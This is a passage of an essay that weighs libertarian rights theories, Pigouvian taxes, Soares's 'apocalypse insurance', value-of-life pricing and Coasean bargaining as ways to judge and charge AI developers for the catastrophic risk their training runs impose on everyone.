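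Nozick discusses a similar idea from Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to pool their risks, so that each may impose normal risks of death on the others and must accept the same from them. Nozick thinks this somewhat unfair, because a child run over at six has never had a chance to endanger anybody. But most adults who walk beside roads also use them, so traffic is fairly easy to defend as an exchange.

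AI developers cannot offer that kind of exchange. A farmer in Malawi does nothing that could kill an AI company's staff, and neither does someone who pays for a chatbot. Two AI companies might say that they endanger each other equally, but that excuses them only to each other. Still, the one-sidedness of a risk is not enough to show that an activity must stop. Fletcher was explaining who should pay for an accident, and dams and chemical plants also impose one-sided dangers, yet we do not think they must close. Equal risks can also be unacceptable, as they would be if every household owned a doomsday machine.

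In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis about Nozick's book, Rabinowitz (1978) blames the whole difficulty on looking at risky acts one at a time. He calls driving a non-aggressive risky act, meaning roughly that it serves a legitimate purpose but endangers others. Nozick treats such an act as something one person does to another, whereas in ordinary life everybody both creates risks and bears them. Rabinowitz thinks people need public rules about who may impose which risks. He thinks we should judge the rules by their results and use some special procedure, perhaps a democratic one, to choose who makes them. He says this much is compatible with Nozick's minimal state.

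A believer in the minimal state could accept a speed limit on these grounds, and perhaps a limit on the most dangerous training runs. An anarcho-capitalist could accept such limits only if a private body set them. Unlike drivers, who put each other at risk, most people who bear the risk of AI do not create any, which weakens the developer's case.

### How a training run fares under each test

The company's model in the earlier example has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If the victims are random, everyone on Earth has a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. This is like the company pointing a revolver with 8,000 chambers and one bullet at each person and pulling the trigger once. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000,000, the revolver has 80 million chambers. The table compares this run with ordinary careful driving.

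| Test | The motorist | The training run | What the verdict on the run depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothbard's overt act and strict proof | Allowed | Allowed | Nobody has suffered an invasion yet |
| Warren's aggressive action | Allowed | Probably allowed | Whether training starts a border crossing or only makes one more likely |
| Imminent catastrophe (the bounded view) | Allowed | Allowed until there is a clear emergency | How close the catastrophe is |
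| Nozick's argument from fear | Allowed | Forbidden, if the risk crosses a border at all | Whether people would be afraid even if they expected compensation |
| Injuries beyond compensation | Forbidden, on a strict reading | Forbidden | Whether anything can compensate the dead |
| Threshold of expected harm | Allowed, unless the line is extremely low | Forbidden at 1 in 100 if the line is moderate, doubtful at 1 in 1,000,000 | The probability, and where the line is |
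| Mack's elbow room | Allowed | Probably forbidden if the risk is high | Whether people need such models in order to live in their own way |
| Fletcher's reciprocity | Excused | Not excused, though the remedy may be payment | Whether the people at risk endanger the company to a similar degree |

The advocate can point out that nobody can compensate the dead, but also needs a test that distinguishes large dangers from small ones. Even a careful motorist might kill someone, so the compensation test alone would lead back to paralysis by forbidding ordinary activities such as driving.

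The threshold test may be more useful here than Nozick's discussion suggests. About 40,000 of roughly 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, so an average American's yearly chance of dying in traffic is about 1 in 8,500. Some 240 million drivers together produce that danger, so one average driver's share of the risk to any particular American is about 1 in 2 trillion a year. The company's riskier training run, at 1 in 8,000, is about 250 million times as dangerous to each person as one driver is. A developer could say that people already accept about as much danger from cars, but that danger comes from all drivers combined.

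With a gap that large, the advocate doesn't need to know exactly where the line falls, just as we can call a lorry-load of sand a heap without knowing how many grains make one. A libertarian who objects that any line would be arbitrary must also explain why she forbids Russian roulette with six chambers but allows people to drive.

The argument weakens quickly as the probability of catastrophe falls. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, the run exposes each person to a 1 in 80 million chance of death, which is still some 25,000 times the risk from one driver. But a more natural comparison is then a coal-fired power station or a chemical works, which may well expose its neighbours to a greater risk, and most libertarians would not call its owners aggressors for that. So the threshold test helps the advocate only if she can defend a fairly high estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

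Nozick's version of the test measures the harm to each person separately, so endangering 8 billion people does not make the violation of any one person's rights worse. If the risk to each person is below the threshold, nobody's rights are violated, however many people are exposed and however many deaths are expected. An economist or a follower of Mill would add up the deaths, but a natural-rights libertarian has a principled reason not to.

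Finally, fifty runs can together exceed a risk limit that none of them exceeds alone. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for each person. Fifty independent runs, each with a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing any given person, would give everyone a more than 1 in 200 chance of dying, even though every company stayed within the limit.

### Whether building AGI is itself an act of aggression

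Some people call the whole enterprise hostile without applying the tests. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work that people can. Its main objection is that someone may stake his own life on a bet that could make him rich, but may not stake other people's lives, even if those people would share the winnings. The author, who is short-sighted, would not thank a stranger for dragging him into an alley, drugging him and correcting his eyes with a laser, even if the operation went perfectly.

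The operation is a good example for libertarians because the lack of consent makes it wrong, not the result. It is also an easier case than AI, because the man in the alley undoubtedly crossed a border when he seized someone and cut into their eyes. The advocate still has to show that exposing people to a risk crosses a border too.

The author also argues that even a safe AGI could be an act of aggression, because whoever controlled it could impose his own values on everyone. He imagines its inventor about to press the button to deploy it while all 8 billion people file past, each with a gun and permission to shoot. He guesses that someone would kill the inventor before the hundredth person passed. He also fears that governments with nuclear weapons might attack a rival to stop it from deploying AGI first. He would prefer that people build specialised tools that leave the choice of goals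 to humans.

The thought experiment establishes less than it seems to. Very few inventions would survive if any one of 8 billion people could veto them, and the author admits that we can't hold a worldwide referendum on each. In the first reply below the essay, a commenter objects that the same argument would apply to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. The commenter grants that industrialisation might in some sense have been an act of aggression, but suspects that treating it that way would have done more harm than good. He values a society in which people are free to build and sell new technologies as long as they obey the law. If getting ahead counted as aggression, every country would have a pretext for attacking a neighbour that was getting ahead.

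The commenter does think AGI could be a special case. Other countries may have good reasons not to build it, such as the risk that an automated army would stage a coup. If a rival built it anyway, it could gain such an advantage that those countries could no longer defend themselves, so they might have to act early. But then the aggression is what the rival could do with its advantage, and a libertarian will want evidence that it intends to do it.

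His objection is stronger against the essay's claims about values than against its claim about risk. The steam engine and the printing press overturned ways of life that people loved, but neither the non-aggression principle nor Nozick's border gives anyone a right to have the surrounding culture stay the same. Some of what factories did, however, was aggression by libertarian standards. Rothbard thought nineteenth-century judges had been wrong to let factory smoke drift over other people's land. He could say so without condemning the steam engine, because the owner could in principle have kept the smoke on his own land. An advocate who borrows from the essay should use its argument about gambling with other people's lives and leave out the clash of values, which would lead the listener to defend earlier technologies such as the railways.

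## Pricing the risk as an externality

A libertarian who doubts that a training run violates anyone's rights may still agree that it imposes a cost on others that the company doesn't pay. An advocate who argues this way has to put a monetary value on the risk, but doesn't have to say at what point a risk becomes a rights violation.

The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou set out the basic idea in 1920. An activity has a private cost, which falls on whoever carries it out, and a social cost, which also includes the damage to everybody else. A factory owner who considers only his private cost will make too much smoke, and Pigou thought a tax could sometimes correct this. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the ideal tax rate equals the marginal external cost, the damage that one more unit of the activity does to other people.

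The same method works for harm that may never happen. Suppose the tank of lead waste beside the family's fence has a 1% chance of bursting each year, and a burst would do $30 million of damage. The average damage is $300,000 a year, the same as from the chimney dust, so the owner should pay the same tax. If a stronger tank costs $80,000 a year and removes the danger, he will buy it to avoid the tax.

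An opinion piece in The National applies Pigou's distinction between private and social cost to frontier AI. It notes that people could see a factory's smoke, trace it to a chimney and eventually put a figure on the damage, whereas they may not know an AI system's full social cost until after it is in use.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why competition may not make developers careful enough. A buyer who hears that a car has faulty brakes will pay less for it, so the maker loses money by selling it. But faulty brakes also kill pedestrians, who can't punish the maker by shopping elsewhere because they weren't going to buy the car. Askell and her colleagues therefore expected companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. They assumed for the sake of argument that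 companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this.

### Apocalypse insurance

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that a libertarian can object to AI development without making an exception to her principles. He said that in a saner world, AI companies would have to buy "apocalypse insurance", and recklessness would raise the premium until they couldn't afford it.

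Soares starts with a neighbour who likes to swing his fists. A libertarian can object to a punch in the face without needing a special exception. She can even let the neighbour punch her if he pays a price she is happy with. If he punches her without paying, he has taken something from her. Soares applies the same reasoning to lead dust, and then to risk.

Some people can do more damage than they can pay for, which leaves their victims to bear the loss. Insurance normally prevents this by pooling money. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing damage worth ten times their wealth, each can put a tenth of their wealth into a pool, which will on average cover the damage.

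Limited liability makes the problem worse, because the victims of a bankrupt company can take what it owns but not what its shareholders own. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning $500 million and a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of damage. On average the gamble earns $450 million and does $2 billion of damage, so nobody who had to bear the whole result would take it. But the shareholders can lose only their $1 billion, an average loss of $100 million, so they expect to gain $350 million. Soares calls limited liability a subsidy to risk, and he regards a gamble like this one, where the company keeps the winnings and other people cover the losses, as a roundabout form of theft.

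When Soares put this to people, they often objected that insurance pays out only after the event. An insurer would sell Alice a cheap policy against her destroying the world, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares replies that Alice must pay each person at risk beforehand, as the price of exposing them. He would apply the same rule to airliners, which have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses below. A strict libertarian could charge airlines for that chance, which would give them a reason to build safer planes.

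As one reader objected, a payment made in advance isn't insurance. It is more like a toll. It also differs from Pigou's tax because the money goes to the people at risk, not the treasury. A libertarian who regards taxation as theft can accept compensation more easily than a tax. Nozick had already considered making risk-takers compensate everyone they endanger, whether or not they are injured.

The word "theft" is harder to defend. An externality isn't necessarily a wrong, so to call the cost theft, Soares has to assume that people have a right not to be put at risk, which Rothbard's followers deny. Another reader noted that one of them, Walter Block, doesn't think flying planes over someone's house violates the non-aggression principle. If nobody has taken anything from the householder, nobody owes her a payment. An advocate speaking to economists can drop the word, but one speaking to natural-rights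 libertarians first has to persuade them that people have a right not to be put at risk.

Soares doubts that the world could run a scheme for pricing the risk, and he does not work one out in detail. He lists several problems, including how to assess the risk and whether anyone should pay on behalf of future people who would never be born. He would like a world in which nobody would trade with companies that couldn't cover their risks. He doesn't expect that, so he calls for governments to shut down AI development.

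### What the bill would come to

One reader tried to estimate the premium. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its total economic output, or about $2,000 trillion, which makes the expected loss $7.6 trillion. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about $100 billion a year for the whole industry, or $12.50 a year for each person on Earth.

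This bill rises in proportion to the risk. It would be about $260 billion a year at a 1% risk and about $1.3 trillion at 5%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

The reader called the sum a vast underestimate, because it counts what people produce but not the value of their lives. Governments put a figure on lives when they decide which safety rules are worth having. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

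The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, a developer owes an American $14,200 for exposing her to a 0.1% chance of death and $142,000 for a 1% chance. The table also includes the two versions of the training run from the earlier example, in which a catastrophe would kill 100 million people at random.

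| Risk of death to each person | Owed to each American | Owed to 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80 million (the run at its safer level) | 18 cents | $60 million |
| 1 in 8,000 (the run at its riskier level) | $1,775 | $600 billion |
| 0.1% | $14,200 | $4.8 trillion |
| 1% | $142,000 | $48 trillion |

A large developer could pay $60 million without much trouble, but not the larger sums. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and in September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If developers could spread the bill for a 0.1% risk over ten years, they would owe Americans about $480 billion a year. The two companies' combined revenue would cover less than a third of that, and about 3% of the annual payment for a 1% risk.

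The clear advantage of a price over the tests for a rights violation is that nobody has to draw a line between the motorist and the AI developer. Using the earlier road figures and a value of $14.2 million per death, the average driver's share of the danger comes to about $2,400 a year. Part of that danger falls on the driver himself, and he can keep driving if he pays for the rest.

Charging developers for the risk they impose on people in other countries is awkward. People with less money pay less for safety, so the value of a statistical life is lower in poor countries. The US Department of Transportation likewise raises its figure as American incomes grow. A developer would therefore owe a farmer in Malawi far less than it would owe a Californian for the same risk. An economist can reply that the figure measures what people would give up for safety, not what they are worth, but that is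 unlikely to satisfy a libertarian who believes everyone has the same rights.

### How firm the price of a life is

American agencies disagree about the dollar value of a life. The Environmental Protection Agency used to count about $11.7 million per life, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Jones uses $10 million. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had issued two years earlier, citing weaknesses in the evidence and the appearance that it was inflating benefits to justify the rules it wanted.

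These disagreements matter less than the uncertainty about the probability. Replacing $14.2 million with $10 million cuts the bill by about 30%, while replacing a 1% risk with a 0.1% risk cuts it by 90%. The two versions of the training run differ by a factor of 10,000.

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of an air-pollution rule because, it said, such figures suggested more certainty than was warranted (Arnold & Porter, 2026). That worry applies even more to AI, where the probability of catastrophe is also a guess. But Fortune complained that leaving the figure out amounts to pricing lives at zero, and the same objection applies to leaving AI risk unpriced, however good the reasons for doing so.

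A more serious problem is that economists measure the value of a statistical life using small risks, but the risks in the bill may be large. At the same rate, someone who pays $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would accept a 1 in 6 chance for about $2.4 million and certain death for $14.2 million. Hardly anyone would accept the last offer, since they wouldn't be alive to spend the money. One of Soares's readers said he would now take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but wouldn't take it for any sum if he already had $50 million.

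The figure also measures what people would pay to be safer, which can't exceed what they have. Apocalypse insurance depends on their willingness to accept, the smallest payment they would take to bear the risk, which has no upper limit. The two amounts may be close for a 1 in 100,000 chance. But a 1% chance is a thousand times larger, and $142,000 is already more than most people earn in a year, so the true price could be well above the figure in the table. It could be higher still because a catastrophe might also kill a person's children, so she couldn't leave them the money.

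The same calculation shows why a developer's own fear of death won't close the gap between private and social cost. An executive who values his life at the official rate would accept a 1% chance of losing it for $142,000. A successful model could easily earn him more than that, and he leaves the risk to everyone else out of his decision.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend on safety

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI, assuming that somebody will build it. He treats the society as one typical person who can either consume her income now or use part of it to lower a one-off risk of extinction. Spending is optimal when the last dollar does as much good in either use. He expresses this condition as

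*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the extinction risk, *V* is the value of the person's future life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. If the risk is 1% and *η* is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety.

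His full model gives much higher figures. In the main case, the risk is 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter. The danger comes after ten years, and the model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is halved, or a life is valued at $5 million, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP.

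Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk from AI, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other main quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

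The zeros come from runs in which the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollar spent on safety buys about $3 worth of protection. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth, and the society should spend nothing. So someone who accepts the model but thinks the risk is 0.1% has no reason to support the spending.

Jones's figure of 8% of GDP is a budget for reducing the danger, not the amount that developers owe, so an advocate who quotes it as the size of the externality is mistaken. If there were a 1% risk that no amount of money could reduce, Jones would spend nothing, while Soares would still bill developers for the full amount. At a 0.1% risk, spending in Jones's main case is zero, although each American's bill in the table is $14,200.

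His results do help her in another way, since they don't depend on the trillions of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. So a libertarian who finds obligations to the unborn far-fetched can still accept the case.

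SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic. Platypus Economics, written by a friend of Jones, says he did the work before the move. Suspicious readers may still want to know about the connection, but the paper includes its equations and assumptions, and anyone can put in different numbers.

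### Taxing what nobody can measure

Jones writes that the labs' actions clearly have "huge externalities", and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Faivre and Cen examine such taxes in detail. They count catastrophic risk as a possible externality because developers take the profits from frontier AI while everyone bears the danger. They also argue that the risk imposes costs even if no catastrophe happens, through people's fear and society's response.

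But they call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative", which leaves no basis for setting the rate of a Pigouvian tax. For the dangers of large models, they suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may be more suitable. It would raise money from the companies that gain most, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't price any particular harm. A developer that halved its risk and made the same profit would owe the same tax. A windfall tax therefore lacks the incentive to reduce risk that Soares's premium is meant to provide, which is the feature of pricing that libertarians are most likely to approve of.

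Faivre and Cen also doubt that every harm should have a price. Charging a company for invading people's privacy, for example, may suggest that it can buy the right to do so. They worry that developers could treat a tax as a licence to continue unsafe work whose harm is irreversible. A natural-rights libertarian would raise the same objection to a company that had paid $142,000 to everyone it might kill, unless each person had freely accepted the money. Getting 8 billion people to agree on a price would be a separate problem.

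### Whether the benefits cancel the bill

A developer can object that if it has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders, it should also get credit for the good it does them. Pigou recognised external benefits as well as external costs, and new knowledge is a standard example of such a benefit. A cure for cancer would help many people who had never paid an AI company anything.

For some people, the benefits could well outweigh the risk. If AI gave a woman a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe but lowered her chance of dying of cancer by two percentage points, she would be safer overall. The same AI might make her healthy grandson less safe, because his risk of cancer is lower to begin with.

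Platypus Economics describes how Jones's earlier work weighs growth against extinction. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Without a catastrophe, people would be about 45 times richer after 40 years, but the chance of a catastrophe by then would be about one in three. The risk is worth taking if every 10% rise in income adds equally to well-being, however rich people already are. If wealth eventually stops making life much better, even a small risk doesn't seem worth taking. Medical progress makes larger risks acceptable because it gives people longer lives, not just more goods.

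The advocate can answer that much of this benefit shouldn't be counted. When people pay for a drug or a chatbot, their payment already rewards the developer for that part of the benefit. The developer also shouldn't get credit for what others would have achieved anyway, a point Soares raises when he asks whether a company may borrow against all the value its AI could create.

For a consequentialist, these deductions shrink the credit but may not eliminate it, and if the remaining credit exceeds the expected harm, the developer owes nothing. A natural-rights libertarian can reject the credit entirely. Nozick argued that nobody may give people benefits they didn't ask for and then demand payment. By the same reasoning, a company that can't charge people for an unrequested cure shouldn't be able to deduct the cure's value from what it owes them for the risk.

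### Paying with the future

A developer without trillions of dollars might offer a share of its future wealth instead, but the reader who worked out the $100 billion premium saw a loophole. Suppose a company says that if it creates superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, it will keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the other 90%. When the premium falls due, it offers humanity 91%. The extra 1% of the universe is surely worth more than $100 billion a year, so the company has paid in full. But it has only changed how it promises to divide wealth it doesn't have, and it is as dangerous as before.

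The reader was just as uneasy about forbidding such offers, because a premium payable only in cash might stop a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia.

Soares had partly anticipated the loophole. He thinks companies should be able to pay with some of the value they create, but doubts that the future of the universe is theirs to give away. The company in the example has no claim to the first 10%, so it isn't paying with anything of its own when it gives up a tenth of that share.

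A simple test would be whether people can immediately sell what they receive. If Anthropic gave a tenth of its shares to the world's population, each person would get about $10 worth at Ball's valuation, and that price would already include whatever investors expected from superintelligence. A developer could say that investors are too pessimistic about utopia, but it would then have to explain why people who had no say should accept its promise at full value when willing investors discount it so heavily.

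### Whether anyone can invent an externality

Some libertarians distrust the language of externalities. One of Soares's critics warned that anyone who wants to restrict a person's liberty can demand that he internalise his externalities, and then make one up. The critic's examples were forbidding hamburgers because of the climate and forbidding gay sex because God might punish the city with a hurricane. Another reader quoted the legal scholar Alexander Volokh, who observes that some people's happiness depends on whether others take drugs or whether anyone develops the Grand Canyon. If such feelings count, every activity has negative externalities. Volokh adds that people can easily fake offence, and that laws against giving offence may encourage people to take offence more often.

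The advocate can reply that she is counting deaths and destroyed property, which libertarians already recognise as harms, and not hurt feelings. To be consistent, she should then leave out fear, which Faivre and Cen include. If developers had to pay for the fear people feel, their opponents could increase the charge just by frightening people.

Another defender of Soares distinguished disputes over paying for an acknowledged harm from disputes over whether someone caused harm at all. For example, a man may admit that his litter harms wildlife but refuse to pay to have it cleared up, whereas a man who doesn't believe in God will deny that his sex life causes hurricanes. The defender thinks the litterer should pay, while disputes about cause and effect need courts whose rulings people respect even when they lose. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case against AI developers, because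 many of them and most of their libertarian supporters deny that the danger is real. That is a dispute about cause and effect, so the advocate has to prove the danger before she can charge anyone for it.

The reader's formula implies that anyone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. A hostile neighbour could allege a chance that small against a biology student or an amateur radio operator, and neither could disprove it. Soares accepts that some costs aren't worth billing for, because the bureaucracy and the discouragement to everyone else would do more harm than the charge would prevent. A libertarian could reasonably insist that nobody pay unless the risk exceeds a minimum and there is evidence of how the harm would happen. Those conditions would protect the student, and they would also exempt an AI developer if its chance of causing a catastrophe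 were really as low as 1 in 25 million.

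## Testing whether the parties could bargain instead

Many free-market readers will answer that nobody needs to tax developers or bill them for the risk, because the people who cause an externality can make a deal with the people who suffer it. According to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, economists of nearly every political persuasion once thought the government should restrain, or at least tax, a rancher whose cattle destroyed a neighbour's crops. The economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if the two neighbours could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the same number of cattle whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage.

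In his example, the first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. The table shows what happens when the rancher has two steers and is considering a third that would earn him either $2 or $5 a year, not counting the damage.

| | The rancher must pay for the crops | The rancher need not pay |
|---|---|---|
| The third steer would earn $2 | He does without it, because he would owe $3 | The farmer pays him between $2 and $3 to do without it |
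| The third steer would earn $5 | He keeps it and pays the farmer $3 | He keeps it, and the farmer bears the $3 loss |

The number of cattle is the same across each row. A rancher who doesn't have to pay for the crops could still get up to $3 from the farmer for giving up the third steer, so keeping it costs him as much as paying $3 would. The law affects only which of them ends up richer. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

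If Coase's argument about bargaining applied to AI, it would considerably weaken the case for restraint. People who feared a new model could pay the company not to train it. If they didn't offer enough, a follower of Coase could conclude that the model was worth the risk.

### Harm in both directions

Coase also objected to asking only how to restrain whoever does the damage. His example is a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase argued that the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), a chapter from a Canadian free-market think tank, explains this to general readers using the example of a town where a paper mill shares a river with kayakers and anglers.

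Stopping AI development likewise harms the developers and the people their models would have helped. In the earlier example, a one-year delay avoided an average of 990,000 deaths from a catastrophe, but 500,000 patients died waiting for a cure. Coase wanted this kind of comparison, and an advocate who treats the delay as harmless leaves out the patients' deaths.

Sometimes the victims can avoid the harm more cheaply than the person who causes it can prevent it. Coase imagines a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. The owner could prevent the smoke for $90, but the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 by moving away or taking precautions. If the government taxes the owner $100 for the smoke, he will spend $90 to prevent it, which is $50 more than the neighbours would have spent to avoid the damage.

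Nobody can move out of range of a worldwide catastrophe. But people can take precautions against some kinds of misuse, such as making power grids harder to attack or stockpiling vaccines. If such precautions were cheaper than restricting AI models and worked as well, an economist would prefer them. It is much harder to name a cheap precaution that outsiders could take against losing control of a very capable system.

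A natural-rights libertarian will reject the idea that harm is reciprocal. When a woman stops a man from shooting at her, she frustrates him but doesn't wrong him, and how much he would have enjoyed it is irrelevant. So the reciprocity argument helps the developer with economists and consequentialists, but the developer still has to show a libertarian who believes in side constraints that it isn't infringing anyone's rights.

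### From two neighbours to 8 billion people

Coase called costless bargaining a "very unrealistic assumption". In practice, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs.

If the law gave everyone a right not to be exposed to the risk of a training run, the company would have to buy everyone's consent. At $1 to contact each person and record an answer, reaching all 8 billion people would cost $8 billion. That is about an eighth of the annual revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic, and several companies could share the expense. For a very safe run, the contact cost might exceed the payment for consent, which came to 18 cents for each American when the risk of death was 1 in 80 million. When the risk was 1 in 8,000, the payment was $1,775, and another dollar would hardly matter.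 So the number of people doesn't prevent a bargain, but the need for all of them to agree might.

Suppose each person is almost certain to accept the company's offer, with a probability of 0.999999, and decides independently of everyone else. In the case of the rancher and the farmer, such odds would make agreement practically certain. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that everyone accepts is still 99.9%, but in a city of a million it is only about 37%. For the whole world, it is

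0.999999^8,000,000,000 ≈ *e*^−8,000

which is a decimal point followed by 3,474 zeros before the first other digit. On average, 8,000 people would refuse. To have an even chance of unanimity, the company would need the probability that any given person refuses to be less than about 1 in 11.5 billion.

The exact figure is unreliable because people don't decide independently. Members of the same church or political movement, for example, might all refuse together. But if each person has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the average number of refusals is still 8,000, however much people influence one another. One in a million is a very low guess, given how many people already oppose the technology.

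A **holdout** is someone whose consent a buyer needs but who refuses or asks a very high price. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the example of a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. Each owner would accept $8,000, or $8 million in all, and the 100,000 townspeople would together pay up to $10 million, so everyone could gain from the sale. But if enough owners ask for more than $10,000, hoping for a larger share of the extra $2 million, the total price rises above $10 million and the sale fails. In the AI case there are 8 billion sellers, and any one of them could demand most of the company's expected profit in return for consent.

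**People who would accept no sum.** Some holdouts would refuse any offer, perhaps because they are already rich or think it wicked to sell their children's safety. The company can't easily tell them from people who want more money, since both refuse. But cheaper negotiation wouldn't change their answer. If they have the right to refuse, the deal fails only because they value their safety more than anything the company can offer.

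If the company has the right to train, she can offer no more than she owns to stop it, which may be far less than she would demand for her consent if the right were hers. So the outcome can depend on who has the right even when bargaining costs nothing. Calabresi and Melamed make the same point about two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. Whoever starts with the right is richer, and wealth affects what people will pay or accept. The Coase theorem therefore works best when the stakes are small compared with people's wealth, as in a dispute over a few steers, and worst when people's lives are at stake.

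**Children and people not yet born.** About 2 billion people are under 15. Parents already accept some risks for their children, such as car journeys, and a company could pay the children's share into a trust. This would solve part of the problem, if we think a parent may sell a child's safety for money. But roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so if the danger comes ten years after the deal, more than a billion people who did not exist when the others signed will face it. They will have the same rights as everybody else but will not have been asked for their consent.

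It is harder to argue on behalf of people whom extinction would prevent from being born, because a libertarian can fairly ask how someone who never exists can have a right to anything. The advocate can leave them out, since the children who will be born before the danger comes are enough to make unanimous consent impossible.

**Nobody can reverse the loss.** If three steers eat more than the farmer expected, he can ask for a higher payment next year. This is one reason bargaining works well for recurring damage. But if people sell their consent because they think the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000,000, and it is really 1 in 100, they may discover the mistake only when the catastrophe happens. After an extinction, there is nobody left to renegotiate. Calabresi and Melamed note that a world without transaction costs would also require perfect knowledge. Nobody knows a frontier model as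 well as the farmer knows what a steer eats.

A company could reduce this problem by buying consent for one small step at a time and publishing what it learned before taking the next. That would help if danger increased gradually and showed up in tests, but not if the first clear sign of trouble was the catastrophe.

### Why the starting point decides the result

When bargaining fails, whoever starts with the right keeps it. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a polluter who has 10,000 neighbours. If the neighbours can forbid the pollution, he probably can't buy them all out, even if polluting is worth more to him than clean air is to them. If he has the right to pollute, they will find it very hard to get together and pay him to stop, even if the pollution does more harm than good.

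With AI, too, the outcome depends on which side the law favours. Suppose a company expects to earn $20 billion from a training run, and each of the world's 8 billion people would pay $10 to prevent it. Together they would pay $80 billion, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But if the company has the right to proceed, each person can free ride, hoping to be kept safe by what others pay, so the run may go ahead. If each person has the right to forbid the run, one refusal will stop it.

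Paying companies to stop would also attract more of them. If the public paid one AI company $20 billion not to train a model, every firm with enough chips would have a reason to announce that it was about to train one. Coase noticed that a rancher might similarly enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay him more to reduce it, but he regarded this as manoeuvring before a lasting agreement. That is reasonable when there is only one rancher, but not when many firms can make the same threat.

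Today a company may generally train a model unless a particular law forbids it, so people bargaining for developers to stop would have to pay them. People might not have paid even if they all wanted to, so the lack of payment doesn't show that they think AI is worth the risk.

### Property rules and liability rules

Since the market won't correct a wrong starting point, somebody has to decide who gets the right and how the law should protect it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take the right without permission if he pays a price set by a court or another official body. If a right is inalienable, its owner may not sell it. The table applies these rules to a training run.

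| Who has the right | Kind of protection | What it means for the run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Property rule | The company needs everyone's consent | One refusal stops even a very safe run |
| The public | Liability rule | The company may train if it pays the official price | Somebody has to price the risk, and people who would have refused have no say |
| The company | Property rule | The company may train unless people pay it to stop | People wait for others to pay |
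| The company | Liability rule | The public may stop the run but must compensate the company | Somebody has to assess the company's loss and divide the bill |
| The public | Inalienable | Nobody may sell their consent, so the run can't go ahead | It forbids even deals that everyone would want |

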